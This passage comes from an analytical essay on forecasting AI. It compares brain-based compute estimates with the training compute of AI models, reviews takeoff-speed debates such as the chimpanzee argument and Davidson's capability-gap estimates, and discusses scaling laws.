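| Lizard | 10^19 | Deep Speech 2, which transcribes speech | 4 × 10^19 |
| Monkey visual cortex | 10^21 | CLIP, which matches images with text | 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | VPT, which plays Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| Human language areas | 10^24 | Chinchilla, a language model | 6 × 10^23 |
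| Whole human brain | 10^25 | none by 2022 | |

Cannell expected AI to become about as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, based on this ranking and the growth of training runs. His rule implies much less compute than most of Cotra's anchors because it has no horizon factor and doesn't assume that AI learns less efficiently than a brain. He argued that Cotra's formula, applied to animals, would have predicted that AI in 2022 was far from matching a monkey's vision, though he thought it already had.

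The strongest part of Cannell's case is the comparison of brain regions with AI systems that do the same job. It also accounts for the brain's role in running the body better than subtracting a percentage does, because comparing a language model with the language areas leaves out the rest of the brain. The whole-brain comparisons are much looser. Cannell at first wrote that VPT played Minecraft as well as expert humans, but withdrew the claim after an organizer of a Minecraft AI competition objected. They also disagreed about whether VPT was as capable as a cat, which no test could settle because neither can do the other's tasks, such as hunting or playing Minecraft.

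The ranking is also an easy test to pass. The full list runs from a roundworm at 10^11 operations to a person at 10^25, so most of the animals would stay in the same order even if several estimates were wrong by a factor of ten. The pilot whale is a harder case, because Cannell accepted the higher of the two disputed neuron counts and then had to explain why the whale isn't cleverer than people. Cannell's explanation was that the whale matures faster and that the ocean offers it little to learn from. This explanation is unnecessary if the lower count is right.

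### One gaming computer

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks much less hardware will be enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer of January 2023 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. His estimate is for mature software, a few years after researchers learn how to build such a system.

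Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's main method but uses the low end of two inputs, 10^14 synapses and 1 FLOP per signal. That gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, and the computer's graphics chip can do 8.3 × 10^13. He considers even this estimate too high, because imitating a machine part by part takes far more computation than doing the machine's job. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, ran at about 3 megahertz, but a program that reproduced its circuits faithfully struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz computer. Less exact programs had run the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. By analogy, Byrnes suggests that an AI that uses the brain's methods without simulating its neurons might need a hundred times less compute, but he doesn't justify that number.

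He also guesses that leaving out brain functions irrelevant to AGI, such as smell, would reduce the compute needed by about a factor of two, which corresponds to the 50% row in the table above. Even in his argument for very low requirements, the lack of a body reduces the estimate much less than better software does.

Memory is a weaker point in Byrnes's case. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* calculates that a single 2021 graphics chip can do enough arithmetic for a brain-sized network but has less than a thousandth of the memory. It would take about 1,000 chips to hold the network, and together they could run about 1,000 copies at once. Byrnes replies that the brain uses its synapses wastefully and stores at most about 10 gigabytes of knowledge. He later raised that limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader pointed out that the savant Kim Peek had reportedly memorized thousands of books. That is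 several times what the gaming chip can hold, but he kept his headline estimate.

His argument also depends on algorithms that nobody had discovered when he wrote. He points out that raising a person to be an engineer at 20 takes only about 20 times the compute of one year of that engineer's work, whereas an estimate based on language models puts the ratio at several hundred million. If future AI learned with as little compute as people do, the hardware needed to train it would also be cheap. The brain shows that such learning is possible, but we can't tell from it when engineers will achieve it.

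### Yudkowsky's objection

Carlsmith, Cannell and Byrnes all start from the human brain but arrive at very different compute requirements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thinks the brain is the wrong place to start. In his view, the compute AGI needs depends on what engineers know how to build, so counting the brain's operations is almost no help in predicting when AGI will arrive. He also expected new methods to make any calculation based on current ones obsolete. If scaling up existing methods would take until the 2050s, he reasoned, researchers would probably find a faster way before then.

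Supporters reply that the anchors were never meant to pinpoint the date of transformative AI. Epoch AI treats the date when training one enormous model becomes affordable as a "soft upper bound", because it considers this an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI. That use of the anchors is reasonable, but it implies that Cotra's median should have been later than her best guess for when AI would arrive by any route. In fact, she expected the model to be too optimistic about the near future and too pessimistic about the distant future, and used about 2050 as her overall median.

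Alexander thinks that no new method of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had appeared by early 2026, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before the 2050s. A 2026 reply to Alexander argues that Yudkowsky deserves more credit, because developers found a new way to improve results without a larger training run when they let models reason at length before answering. GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. One reader objected that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training for long.

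The reply also disputes the estimates themselves. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. But a factor with no connection to the question can be wrong by any amount, and the reply argues that the nematodes are such a factor. This is a good reason to drop the evolution anchor, but Alexander reports that the forecast barely moves even if the medium-horizon network is the only anchor left. The more serious problem is that the horizon itself was a guess covering nine orders of magnitude, and a weighted average of guesses isn't necessarily close to the truth.

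### Current models against the anchors

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Estimates for later models are about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, 5 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and more than 10^26 for GPT-4.5, which came out in early 2025. If the largest runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year after GPT-4.5, they reached about 10^27 by the end of 2026. That is a thousand times what a human brain computes in 30 years by Cotra's central estimate, and a hundred times by Cannell's.

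GPT-4 had therefore passed Cannell's figure for a person by 2023, but it still fell far short of people on long tasks. Either his rule leaves out something important, such as the quality of the learning algorithm, or his estimate for the brain is too low. He did expect algorithms to lag behind hardware, and the period he gave for human-level AI has only just begun.

Cotra's anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so comparing them fairly with current training runs means adjusting for six years of algorithmic progress. At 3.0-fold a year, that is a factor of about 700, which makes the largest runs of late 2026 equivalent to roughly 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is well past the median for the lifetime anchor, though the runs have not yet had an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. It is also about a tenth of the short-horizon median. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the largest runs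 would reach the short-horizon median in about a year and the medium-horizon median in 2031.

Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each data point in training. It differs from the length of the tasks a model can complete, which the evaluation group METR measures. Alexander conflates the two when he considers the short-horizon anchor already refuted because AI systems can do tasks that take people seconds or minutes and still aren't AGI. Leading models can now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. They learned mostly by predicting the next word, which has a horizon of about a second, and then practiced a smaller amount on longer tasks. Models can evidently learn to do long tasks without equally long horizons throughout training, which favors the shorter horizons.

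Today's models also seem to be much smaller than Cotra expected. A language model performs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each word or part of a word. A model using a trillion parameters at a human reading speed of four words per second would therefore perform about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of Cotra's central figure for the brain. The lack of a body can't explain much of that difference, because even a 57% overhead accounts for a factor of only 2.3. The rest could come from an overestimate of the brain's computation, more efficient algorithms for working with text, or human abilities that the models still lack.

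## Takeoff arguments drawn from brain size

Some arguments about takeoff speed compare brains of different sizes to estimate how fast ability rises as compute grows. The best known compares humans with chimpanzees. Biological anchors, by contrast, mostly start from the human brain alone.

### People and chimpanzees

A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, and the two species shared an ancestor only a few million years ago. Yet only humans have built nuclear reactors, landed on the Moon, or done anything comparable. If tripling the brain made that difference, a similarly modest increase in compute might take an AI from a chimpanzee's level to a person's. At the recent growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute triples in less than six months. Tripling the size of a model takes about 11 months if training compute rises with the square of model size.

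Yudkowsky's own version depends less on size. In an online discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but less than 10% of our impact on the world. Human brains evolved for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, yet they could also do nuclear physics. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. Yudkowsky infers that a small change to a brain's design can make it useful for a huge range of new problems, and that AI researchers could come across a similar change. AI systems built just before that change might have nearly all the same components and still have little effect on the economy.

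In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky writes that the human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but that this "tells us very little" because most of the difference between the species is almost certainly in the brain's algorithms. The size of an organ can change quickly when natural selection favours it, so if a larger brain had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, into a person, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner.

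Yudkowsky argues that the growth of human ancestors' brains is evidence against sharply diminishing returns over that period, and so against the idea that brains had already reached a ceiling. Suppose a mutation lets an animal do the same thinking with 19% of its body's energy instead of 20%. If further thinking is worth little, or if extra neurons add little to it, natural selection should favor saving the energy, and brains should shrink as their design improves. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so he infers that better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. He acknowledges that this doesn't show how large the returns were. A richer diet could also have made a large brain easier to feed, which would explain some of the growth without any change in returns.

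### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered the chimpanzee argument in his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds". According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the post revisited arguments by the economist Robin Hanson that AI would advance gradually. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's reply at length.

Christiano argues that natural selection wasn't steadily favouring the abilities that make people so successful. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on designing technology, doing science or building on what earlier generations learned. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things but never spread because they brought little benefit. Once these abilities became useful, they could improve very quickly. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from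 passing on knowledge even if their group gains a lot.

AI developers, unlike evolution, try to make every system useful. If a simple change would make an AI much more useful, they should adopt it early. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly. He counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expects roughly normal growth until an AI abruptly takes over.

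Yudkowsky calls Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance because, he says, it gives a reason why AI might develop differently from human intelligence but doesn't derive the smooth curve Christiano expects. He also doubts that an invention with 95% of the necessary ideas usually has even 10% of the impact. He asks, for example, which earlier cryptocurrency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

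*Continuing the takeoffs debate* raises the different problem that developers can overlook things too. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after the book *Perceptrons* persuaded many of them that the approach was a dead end. Developers also don't design a modern AI in detail. They choose a training objective, and training adjusts the parameters. If the abilities they care about most are hard to measure, they may have to train for something easier to measure and hope those abilities follow. Broad reasoning ability could then appear suddenly as a by-product, much as it may have in people.

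The essay gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement to AI. Christiano's reply would have a 15% chance of being right if it needed both conditions and they were independent, but the second is stricter than his argument requires. Progress can be fairly smooth even if researchers miss some simple improvements, as long as no single one is worth as much as the difference between a chimpanzee and a person.

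AI has so far had more useful intermediate stages than the chimpanzee argument suggests. In 2021 Yudkowsky described GPT-3 and the game-playing system MuZero as less deeply general than a chimpanzee. Today's models can do a day's software work but still fall short of people at other work, whereas no animal between chimpanzees and people could do a tenth of an engineer's job. The record so far supports Christiano's view that progress would be gradual, though a later change in design could still produce a jump.

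### Language and culture

Another reply is that most of the difference in achievement comes from language and culture. People learn from what millions of others have worked out over generations, while a chimpanzee has to discover most of what it knows or copy it from a few companions. The experiments by Herrmann and colleagues fit this account, since young children were far ahead of chimpanzees at learning from others but not at physical problems.

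A related argument starts from the fact that evolution produced brains that learn during a lifetime, after which human abilities grew far faster than genes could change. Some researchers expect the same in AI, with training producing an inner learning process that improves much faster than training itself. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* replies similarly that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains that in a species without culture "death wipes out" what each generation learned, so only genetic changes carry over. Culture removed that bottleneck. AI training has never had it to the same degree, because developers can keep a model's parameters and train every model on the stored writing of earlier generations.

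Culture could take off abruptly because a small improvement in memory or attention can greatly increase how much knowledge a group keeps. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − p) generations, which is 10 generations at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites experiments that support this pattern and treats it as a reason AI abilities might also rise quickly. It gives a 40% chance that other animals lack advanced culture mainly because it would be of little use to them without better general and social skills. It gives 45% to a lack of selection for cultural skills, which is closest to Christiano's account, and 15% to the skills being too complex for those animals to acquire.

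The timing also favours culture as the explanation. People with brains about as large as ours lived by hunting and gathering for more than 100,000 years. Reactors and spacecraft came in the last century, with no increase in brain size. Comparing a Moon landing with a chimpanzee's use of sticks therefore greatly exaggerates what the extra brain tissue achieved by itself. The extra tissue may still have been necessary. Yudkowsky notes that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly between brains.

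He also questions whether culture was a one-time gain. If people crossed the threshold when they began to speak, it is odd that the printing press and the Industrial Revolution brought such large gains later. AI systems could share knowledge much better than people do, because developers can copy everything one system has learned to thousands of others. That is a reason to expect AI to have large effects, but it doesn't increase the return to a larger brain. The chimpanzee comparison can't separate the effects of size, design and culture, so forecasters can't use it to estimate the return to size alone.

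### New abilities from a fixed plan

A smooth slope would not capture the full effect of size if a larger brain with the same design gained entirely new kinds of ability. In *The grammar of mammalian brain capacity* (2016), Rodriguez and Granger propose how this could happen. They observe that mammalian brains follow a plan so regular that total size predicts the size of almost every part, and that the cortex takes up a growing share as brains get larger. Anatomists have searched the human brain for a special circuit that could explain language and have found only slight differences. Rodriguez and Granger therefore suggest that language came from having more of the same circuits.

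Their explanation uses the theory of formal grammars, which classifies patterns by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. For example, a machine with a fixed number of internal states can't recognise every string made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb", because it has too few states to count a long enough run of a's. It can if it also has a stack, a memory in which only the most recently stored item is accessible. The machine stores an item for each "a", removes one for each "b", and accepts the string if the stack is empty at the end. Human sentences have dependencies that a single ordinary stack can't handle, but a machine can process them if it can store stacks inside other stacks.

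Rodriguez and Granger conjecture that loops between the cortex and the hippocampus act as stacks, which store items and retrieve them in reverse order. The hippocampus does something similar during navigation, when it replays sequences of activity both forwards and backwards. A brain with more cortex relative to its deeper structures could nest more stacks. Gradual growth would then produce a sudden change, because the first nesting would let a brain learn new kinds of grammar. Each additional level would add less. They suggest that these diminishing returns may help explain why human brains stopped growing and have shrunk slightly in the past 20,000 to 30,000 years.

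Nobody has shown that the hippocampus works as a stack, so this account of what brain circuits compute is still a hypothesis. Behaviour alone is weak evidence for it, since a simpler machine can imitate any of these grammars up to a fixed depth. The ratio of cortical neurons to neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum also can't explain language by itself. The elephant's ratio is about 8, a third of the human ratio, which could explain why a larger brain didn't give elephants language. But the bonnet macaque's ratio is higher than ours, so total size or something else must matter as well.

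The proposal shows that a smooth increase in size can produce an abrupt gain without a new design, but it doesn't imply that AI will have another such gain. Language models already handle human syntax, so they have passed the only threshold that Rodriguez and Granger identify, and the proposal predicts diminishing returns after it.

### Davidson's conversion

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a 2023 extension of Cotra's model, turns these comparisons into amounts of compute. It measures the effective FLOP gap, in orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten), between AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do virtually all of them. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020, and says AI can do a task "readily" if organisations could profitably put it to work within a year.

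His chimpanzee estimate assumes that the difference between a chimpanzee and a person is enough to cross the gap. The human brain does about three times as much computation per second, and he adds another factor of about three for better algorithms, for a total of roughly ten. There are then two ways to convert this into training compute:

- If an AI's running compute has to rise tenfold, its training compute rises a hundredfold by the square rule, which gives a gap of 2 OOMs.
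- If training compute corresponds to what a brain uses while learning over a lifetime, it rises only tenfold, because chimpanzees and people learn for about the same length of time. This gives a gap of 1 OOM.

Davidson also compares people with rats, on the assumption that rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks if they had evolved to do them. He puts the difference in synapses at 2 OOMs and adds one for algorithms. The square rule doubles these 3 OOMs to 6. The lifetime method gives 4.5, because people also learn for about 30 times as long. He summarises the range as 4 to 6 OOMs but finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible. Even the rat range may be too low, since a person has about 430 times as many neurons as a rat, or 2.6 OOMs.

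Both estimates depend on judging which animal could do a fifth of human work, and no experiment can settle that. Choosing a rat instead of a chimpanzee changes each estimate by several orders of magnitude.

### From IQ points to compute

Davidson's other conversion uses differences between people. From studies of brain volume and IQ, he estimates that a 10% larger brain raises IQ by about 4.5 points. This agrees with the correlation of 0.24 that Pietschnig and colleagues found, if brain volume has a standard deviation of 8%. A tenfold increase is the same as about 24 successive increases of 10%:

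ln(10) / ln(1.1) ≈ 24.2

24.2 × 4.5 ≈ 109 IQ points

If AI models follow the same relationship, a model ten times as large gains about 110 IQ points. Davidson assumes that increase, from an IQ of 45 to 155, would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large needs a hundred times the training compute, so the gap is about two orders of magnitude.

Other reasonable assumptions give a smaller gap. People with larger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from, so a tenfold larger brain uses only ten times as much compute to learn, which makes the gap 1 OOM. The gap also halves if an IQ range of 70 to 125 is enough, and making both changes reduces it to 0.5 OOMs.

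The slope may be too steep. The sibling studies, which are better evidence of causation, imply about 2.7 IQ points per standard deviation of brain size, or about 80 points per tenfold increase. Using that slope raises the estimate from 2 OOMs to 2.7.

The gap could also depend on how much of the brain serves the body. If a fixed 39% of an average brain does so, as in the overhead model, a tenfold increase in thinking capacity adds only about 68 points, and the gap grows from 2 OOMs to 3.2. With an overhead of 14%, the gap is 2.3 OOMs.

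### Why Davidson's overall guess was about 4

Davidson emphasises a larger objection, that AI doesn't resemble a person with a low IQ. Someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers mentally, but calculators have long been able to. AI can be far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others. It may reach the 20% mark early, by doing the tasks that suit it best, and still need much more compute for the hardest ones. This makes the gap wider than a comparison of general ability suggests. Davidson takes about 1 OOM as the direct result from human brains but raises his best guess to 2 or 3 for this reason.

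The table gives the evidence he weighs, and how much weight he puts on each kind from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Suggested gap (OOMs) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Different training horizons | more than 5 | 2 |
| Differences between kinds of AI task | about 5 | 4 |
| Progress within one kind of AI task | about 5 | 3 |
| Animal brains | about 3 | 2 |
| Human brains | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller, but no figure | 4 |

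The compute needed for training can vary greatly between tasks. AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II, had about as many parameters as GPT-1, an early language model, but needed some 10,000 times as much compute to train. If some jobs require AlphaStar's kind of training and others require only GPT-1's, the gap is at least 4 orders of magnitude.

The last row works in the opposite direction. Suppose an AI can write a presentation but only from a carefully formatted plan. Preparing that plan might take so much effort that nobody uses the AI until it can do the whole job. Many jobs share subtasks, so AI might then become able to do most of these jobs at around the same time.

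Davidson's overall guess of 4 OOMs is a judgment, but it is close to the weighted average of the rows with figures, which is 4.2 if "more than 5" counts as 5 and "2 to 3" as 2.5. Without the two rows based on brains, the average is 5. The brain comparisons therefore lower his estimate somewhat, but it rests mostly on evidence from AI.

He wouldn't have been surprised by a gap of 1 or 8 orders of magnitude (OOMs). His estimate also depends on how much compute full automation needs, because AI in 2022 was still well short of the 20% mark. If 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is enough for all cognitive tasks, the 20% mark and full automation must be close together, and his guess falls to 2 or 3 OOMs. If the requirement is 10^38 FLOP or more, his guess rises to 5 or 6 OOMs.

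### Standard deviations per tenfold increase

The gap depends on how much more able an AI has to become and how much ability each tenfold increase in compute adds. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates the second directly. It measures ability in standard deviations (SDs) of human performance. One SD, or 15 IQ points, separates an average person from someone better than 84% of people.

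The estimate from brains assumes that one SD of brain size is about 12% of brain volume and goes with 0.3 SDs of IQ. A tenfold increase is then about 20 SDs of brain size:

ln(10) / ln(1.12) ≈ 20.3

20.3 × 0.3 ≈ 6 SDs of IQ

If training compute rises in proportion to brain size, the return is 6 SDs per OOM of compute. If it rises with the square of brain size, each OOM of compute enlarges the model only about threefold, and the return is 3 SDs. The post also considers that larger brains may have more synapses per unit of volume, so a brain 12% larger might have 19% more synapses. The post gives a return of 5 SDs per OOM for this case, but its inputs give about 4.

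Redwood Research gets a much lower figure from language models. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by 1.2 SDs on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and by 0.5 to 1.9 SDs on four other tests, for an average gain of 1.2 SDs. GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, so the return was about 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. OpenAI's later reasoning models also improved by about 1 SD on programming and mathematics contests from o1-preview to o1 and again from o1 to o3, each time with roughly ten times as much compute for reasoning training.

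People who take such tests are a selected group. Law school applicants, for example, vary less in ability than the general population, so 1 SD among them is a smaller difference than 1 SD of IQ. The language models' return may therefore be lower than 1 SD of IQ per OOM. Models can also do better on exams than at the work the exams are meant to predict.

The post estimates 1.2 SDs per OOM, with "huge error bars". The estimate gives more weight to language models because it is meant to extend the recent trend in AI, but the brain data raise it slightly. It also assumes that part of each tenfold gain goes to running three times as many copies of the AI at 1.25 times the speed, so a tenfold increase could raise ability by more than 1.2 SDs if all of it went to ability.

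The brain figures could be too high because the link between brain size and IQ partly reflects ageing, or harmful mutations that affect both. They could also be too low because developers can give a larger model more data to learn from, while a larger brain doesn't come with more experience. Redwood Research thinks returns will move closer to the brain figures as AI becomes strongly superhuman, but it offers no measurement to support this.

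### The IQ slope outside the human range

Both conversions extend a slope from people to a tenfold difference in size, so it is worth checking what the same slope predicts for animals. With Davidson's figure of 4.5 points per 10%, the formula is:

predicted IQ = 100 + 4.5 × ln(brain size / human average) / ln(1.1)

The predicted IQ for a brain a third the size of ours, slightly larger than a chimpanzee's, is 48. A person with an IQ of 48 has a serious intellectual disability but can usually hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee can do. The predicted IQ for an elephant's 4,700-gram brain is about 160, a level that only about one person in 30,000 reaches. For a macaque's 87-gram brain, it is about −29.

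A different slope can't fix these errors. Doubling it would put the chimpanzee-sized brain 104 points below the mean, which is more plausible, but would put the elephant almost 120 points above it. Using cortical neurons instead of brain size improves the order, putting elephants about 50 points below people and chimpanzees about 43 points below. But chimpanzees would still have an IQ of 57, so the formula underestimates how far they are from people.

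The failure shows that the human slope measures the effect of brain size only when most other things are equal, as they are among people. Elephants have far fewer neurons per gram of cortex than humans do, and chimpanzees lack language and their brains probably use different algorithms.

AI development also mixes size with other changes. Comparing a larger model with a smaller one of the same design is like comparing people with larger and smaller brains. A new generation of models usually also has better algorithms and data, which makes it more like a new species. Effective compute combines gains from size with gains from algorithms and data, but the slope from human brains covers only size.

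Even for size alone, a tenfold increase is between five and six times as long, on a logarithmic scale, as the range that covers 95% of people. Within the human range, it is nearly impossible to tell whether IQ rises linearly with brain size or with its logarithm. For a brain 20% larger than average, the logarithmic rule adds 8.6 IQ points and the linear rule adds 9. For a brain ten times as large as average, the logarithmic rule adds 109 points and the linear rule adds 405.

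IQ also measures how people rank against each other, not absolute ability. Psychologists fit those ranks to a bell curve, so a score of −29, or of 209 for a brain ten times the human size, has no agreed meaning. The animal predictions are therefore a rough check on whether the slope gives sensible results, and the slope fails by a wide margin in both directions. It is reasonable evidence that a somewhat larger AI of the same design would be somewhat more capable, but poor evidence for how much compute separates a weak AI from one that can do every job.

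### Takeoff speed under each slope

The gap implies a takeoff time once it is divided by the growth rate of effective compute:

years = gap in OOMs / OOMs gained per year

In a worked example in the *Takeoff speeds report*, effective compute grows about threefold a year, so crossing a gap of 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) takes 13 years. At the more recent rate of 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 OOMs, crossing the same gap takes less than six years.

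The table uses the recent rate. For the slopes in SDs, it assumes AI has to gain 110 IQ points, or 7.3 SDs, as in Davidson's conversion.

| Basis | Gap (OOMs) | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|
| Human brains, Davidson's lowest estimate | 0.5 | 6 months |
| Chimpanzee to human | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 years |
| Human brains, 6 SDs per OOM | 1.2 | 14 months |
| Human brains, 3 SDs per OOM | 2.4 | 2.4 years |
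| Davidson's overall guess | 4 | 3.9 years |
| Rat to human | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 years |
| Redwood Research's choice, 1.2 SDs per OOM | 6.1 | 5.9 years |
| Language models, 1 SD per OOM | 7.3 | 7.1 years |

These times assume steady growth. If AI takes over much of the work of improving AI, effective compute could grow much faster and shorten every time in the table. Growth could also slow if money, electricity or chips run short. The 7.3 SDs are only a rough guess, because AI's abilities are so uneven that no single IQ describes its starting point.

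Even in the slowest row, AI would go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to nearly all of it in about seven years, which is fast by historical standards. But governments and safety researchers would have far more time to learn from weaker systems than they would if the change took six months.

The table can't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because every row is based on the assumption that ability rises steadily with effective compute. Yudkowsky rejects that assumption because he thinks the return to hardware changes whenever algorithms improve. If he is right, an advance in design could close most of the gap at once, whatever the earlier slope.

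Whether an AI has a body affects the forecast length of takeoff much less than the choice of slope does. Correcting the human slope for a fixed overhead of 39% adds about 14 months to a two-year takeoff, and correcting for an overhead of 14% adds about four months. Using the language-model slope instead adds about five years.

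## Measured returns to compute in AI systems

Takeoff estimates based on brains rely on how cognitive ability varies with brain size in people or animals. Developers can measure the returns to AI compute directly by training many models of different sizes and comparing the results, with no need to correct for body size.

### The scaling law

The usual yardstick in these comparisons is the loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, give the standard formula:

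L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from too few parameters and too little data. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to many training runs. For Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, E was 1.69, α was 0.34 and β was 0.29.

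Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters:

C ≈ 6ND

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

On a fixed budget, a larger model has to make do with less data. The best size is the one where a slight increase in N lowers the loss exactly as much as the matching cut in D raises it, which happens when α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. Substituting D = C/(6N) gives:

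N ∝ C^(β/(α + β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half. A hundred times the compute is then enough to train a model ten times as large on ten times the data, which is the square rule that Cotra and Davidson use. Chinchilla's constants give an exponent of 0.46, and Shukor and colleagues found 0.53 for models that learn from images and text.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made these laws famous in 2020 by showing that loss falls smoothly as model size, data and compute grow. They recommended using most extra compute to make models larger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the largest models of the time were trained on far too little data for their size, and trained Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Splitting extra compute evenly between size and data still holds for newer designs. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues,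 2026) found that α and β are both 0.34 for text in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

With those exponents, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 32% of the remaining reducible loss, L − E. Loss isn't the same as ability, though, because the same small drop in loss can come with a large improvement on one task and none on another.

### Scaling since 2024

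The formula covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend a great deal of compute on reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training makes successful approaches more likely. In run-time reasoning, a trained model works through a problem at length before it answers. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it reported that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose by a roughly constant amount each time either kind of compute was multiplied by a given factor.

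Gains on any one test must flatten, because no score can exceed 100%. Run-time reasoning has no counterpart in comparisons of brain size, since a person can think longer about a problem without a larger brain.

Ho, Denain and colleagues combine many tests into one scale, which gives a rough value for k, the ability that each tenfold increase in compute adds. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above the original GPT-4 on this scale and used about 2.5 times as much training compute. If algorithms improved 3.0-fold a year, they improved about 14-fold in the 29 months between the two models. Effective compute therefore rose about 35-fold, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, which makes k about 0.7 units. The true return to training compute is probably lower, because GPT-5 also gained from reasoning at run time.

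Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the leading models of November 2026 scored above that trend. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, each tenfold increase added about 14 points. The scores show no sign of diminishing returns so far, but they can't be used to separate the effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better algorithms.

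### Why enlarging a brain is different

Developers usually give a larger model more data, but a person with a larger brain gets no extra years of childhood, so the equivalent change in the formula is to raise N and keep D the same. The table shows how much of the reducible loss each kind of growth removes, starting from a model with the best balance of size and data and using 0.34 for both exponents.

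| Increase in compute | Size and data grow together | Only size grows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 32% | 27% |
| 100 times | 54% | 40% |
| 1,000 times | 69% | 45% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 50% |

Growing only the model works nearly as well at first as growing the model and its training data together, but it cannot remove the half of the loss that comes from limited data. A slope taken from brains therefore underestimates the returns to AI compute, and the error grows with the range of compute considered.

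This also affects Davidson's conversion from IQ points. His higher estimate assumes a hundredfold increase in the AI's compute, which includes training on ten times the data, but it bases the benefit on people whose larger brains came with no extra data. By the formula, an AI that grows in both size and data can match the gain from a tenfold larger brain with only about 0.8 orders of magnitude more compute. If brains start out balanced, this favours his lower estimate of 1 over his higher estimate of 2.

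A brain's size and the amount of data it receives may be far from balanced. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. A brain that takes in ten inputs a second, the top of Cotra's range, receives about 10^10 in 30 years, or one for every 10,000 synapses. If a synapse were equivalent to a parameter and an input to a token, the loss from limited data would be about 60 times the loss from limited size, and a larger brain would barely help. But the sibling studies suggest that larger brains do help. A formula fitted to language models can't predict the returns to brain size, because a second of vision contains far more information than a word, and brains may also learn more from each experience.

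In *From generative AI to the brain*, Gros (2025) uses scaling laws to suggest why human brains stopped growing. He starts from a rule found in game-playing AI, that the performance of fully trained networks rises in proportion to their number of parameters. By that rule, a brain twice as large would eventually perform twice as well. But training compute rises with the square of size, so if an ordinary brain takes 15 years to train, the doubled one would take four times as long, or 60 years. Gros adds that performance in machine learning often stays fairly flat for most of training and rises late. He infers that a person with the larger brain would do worse than others for the first 40 to 50 years, and that natural selection may therefore not have favored such a brain.

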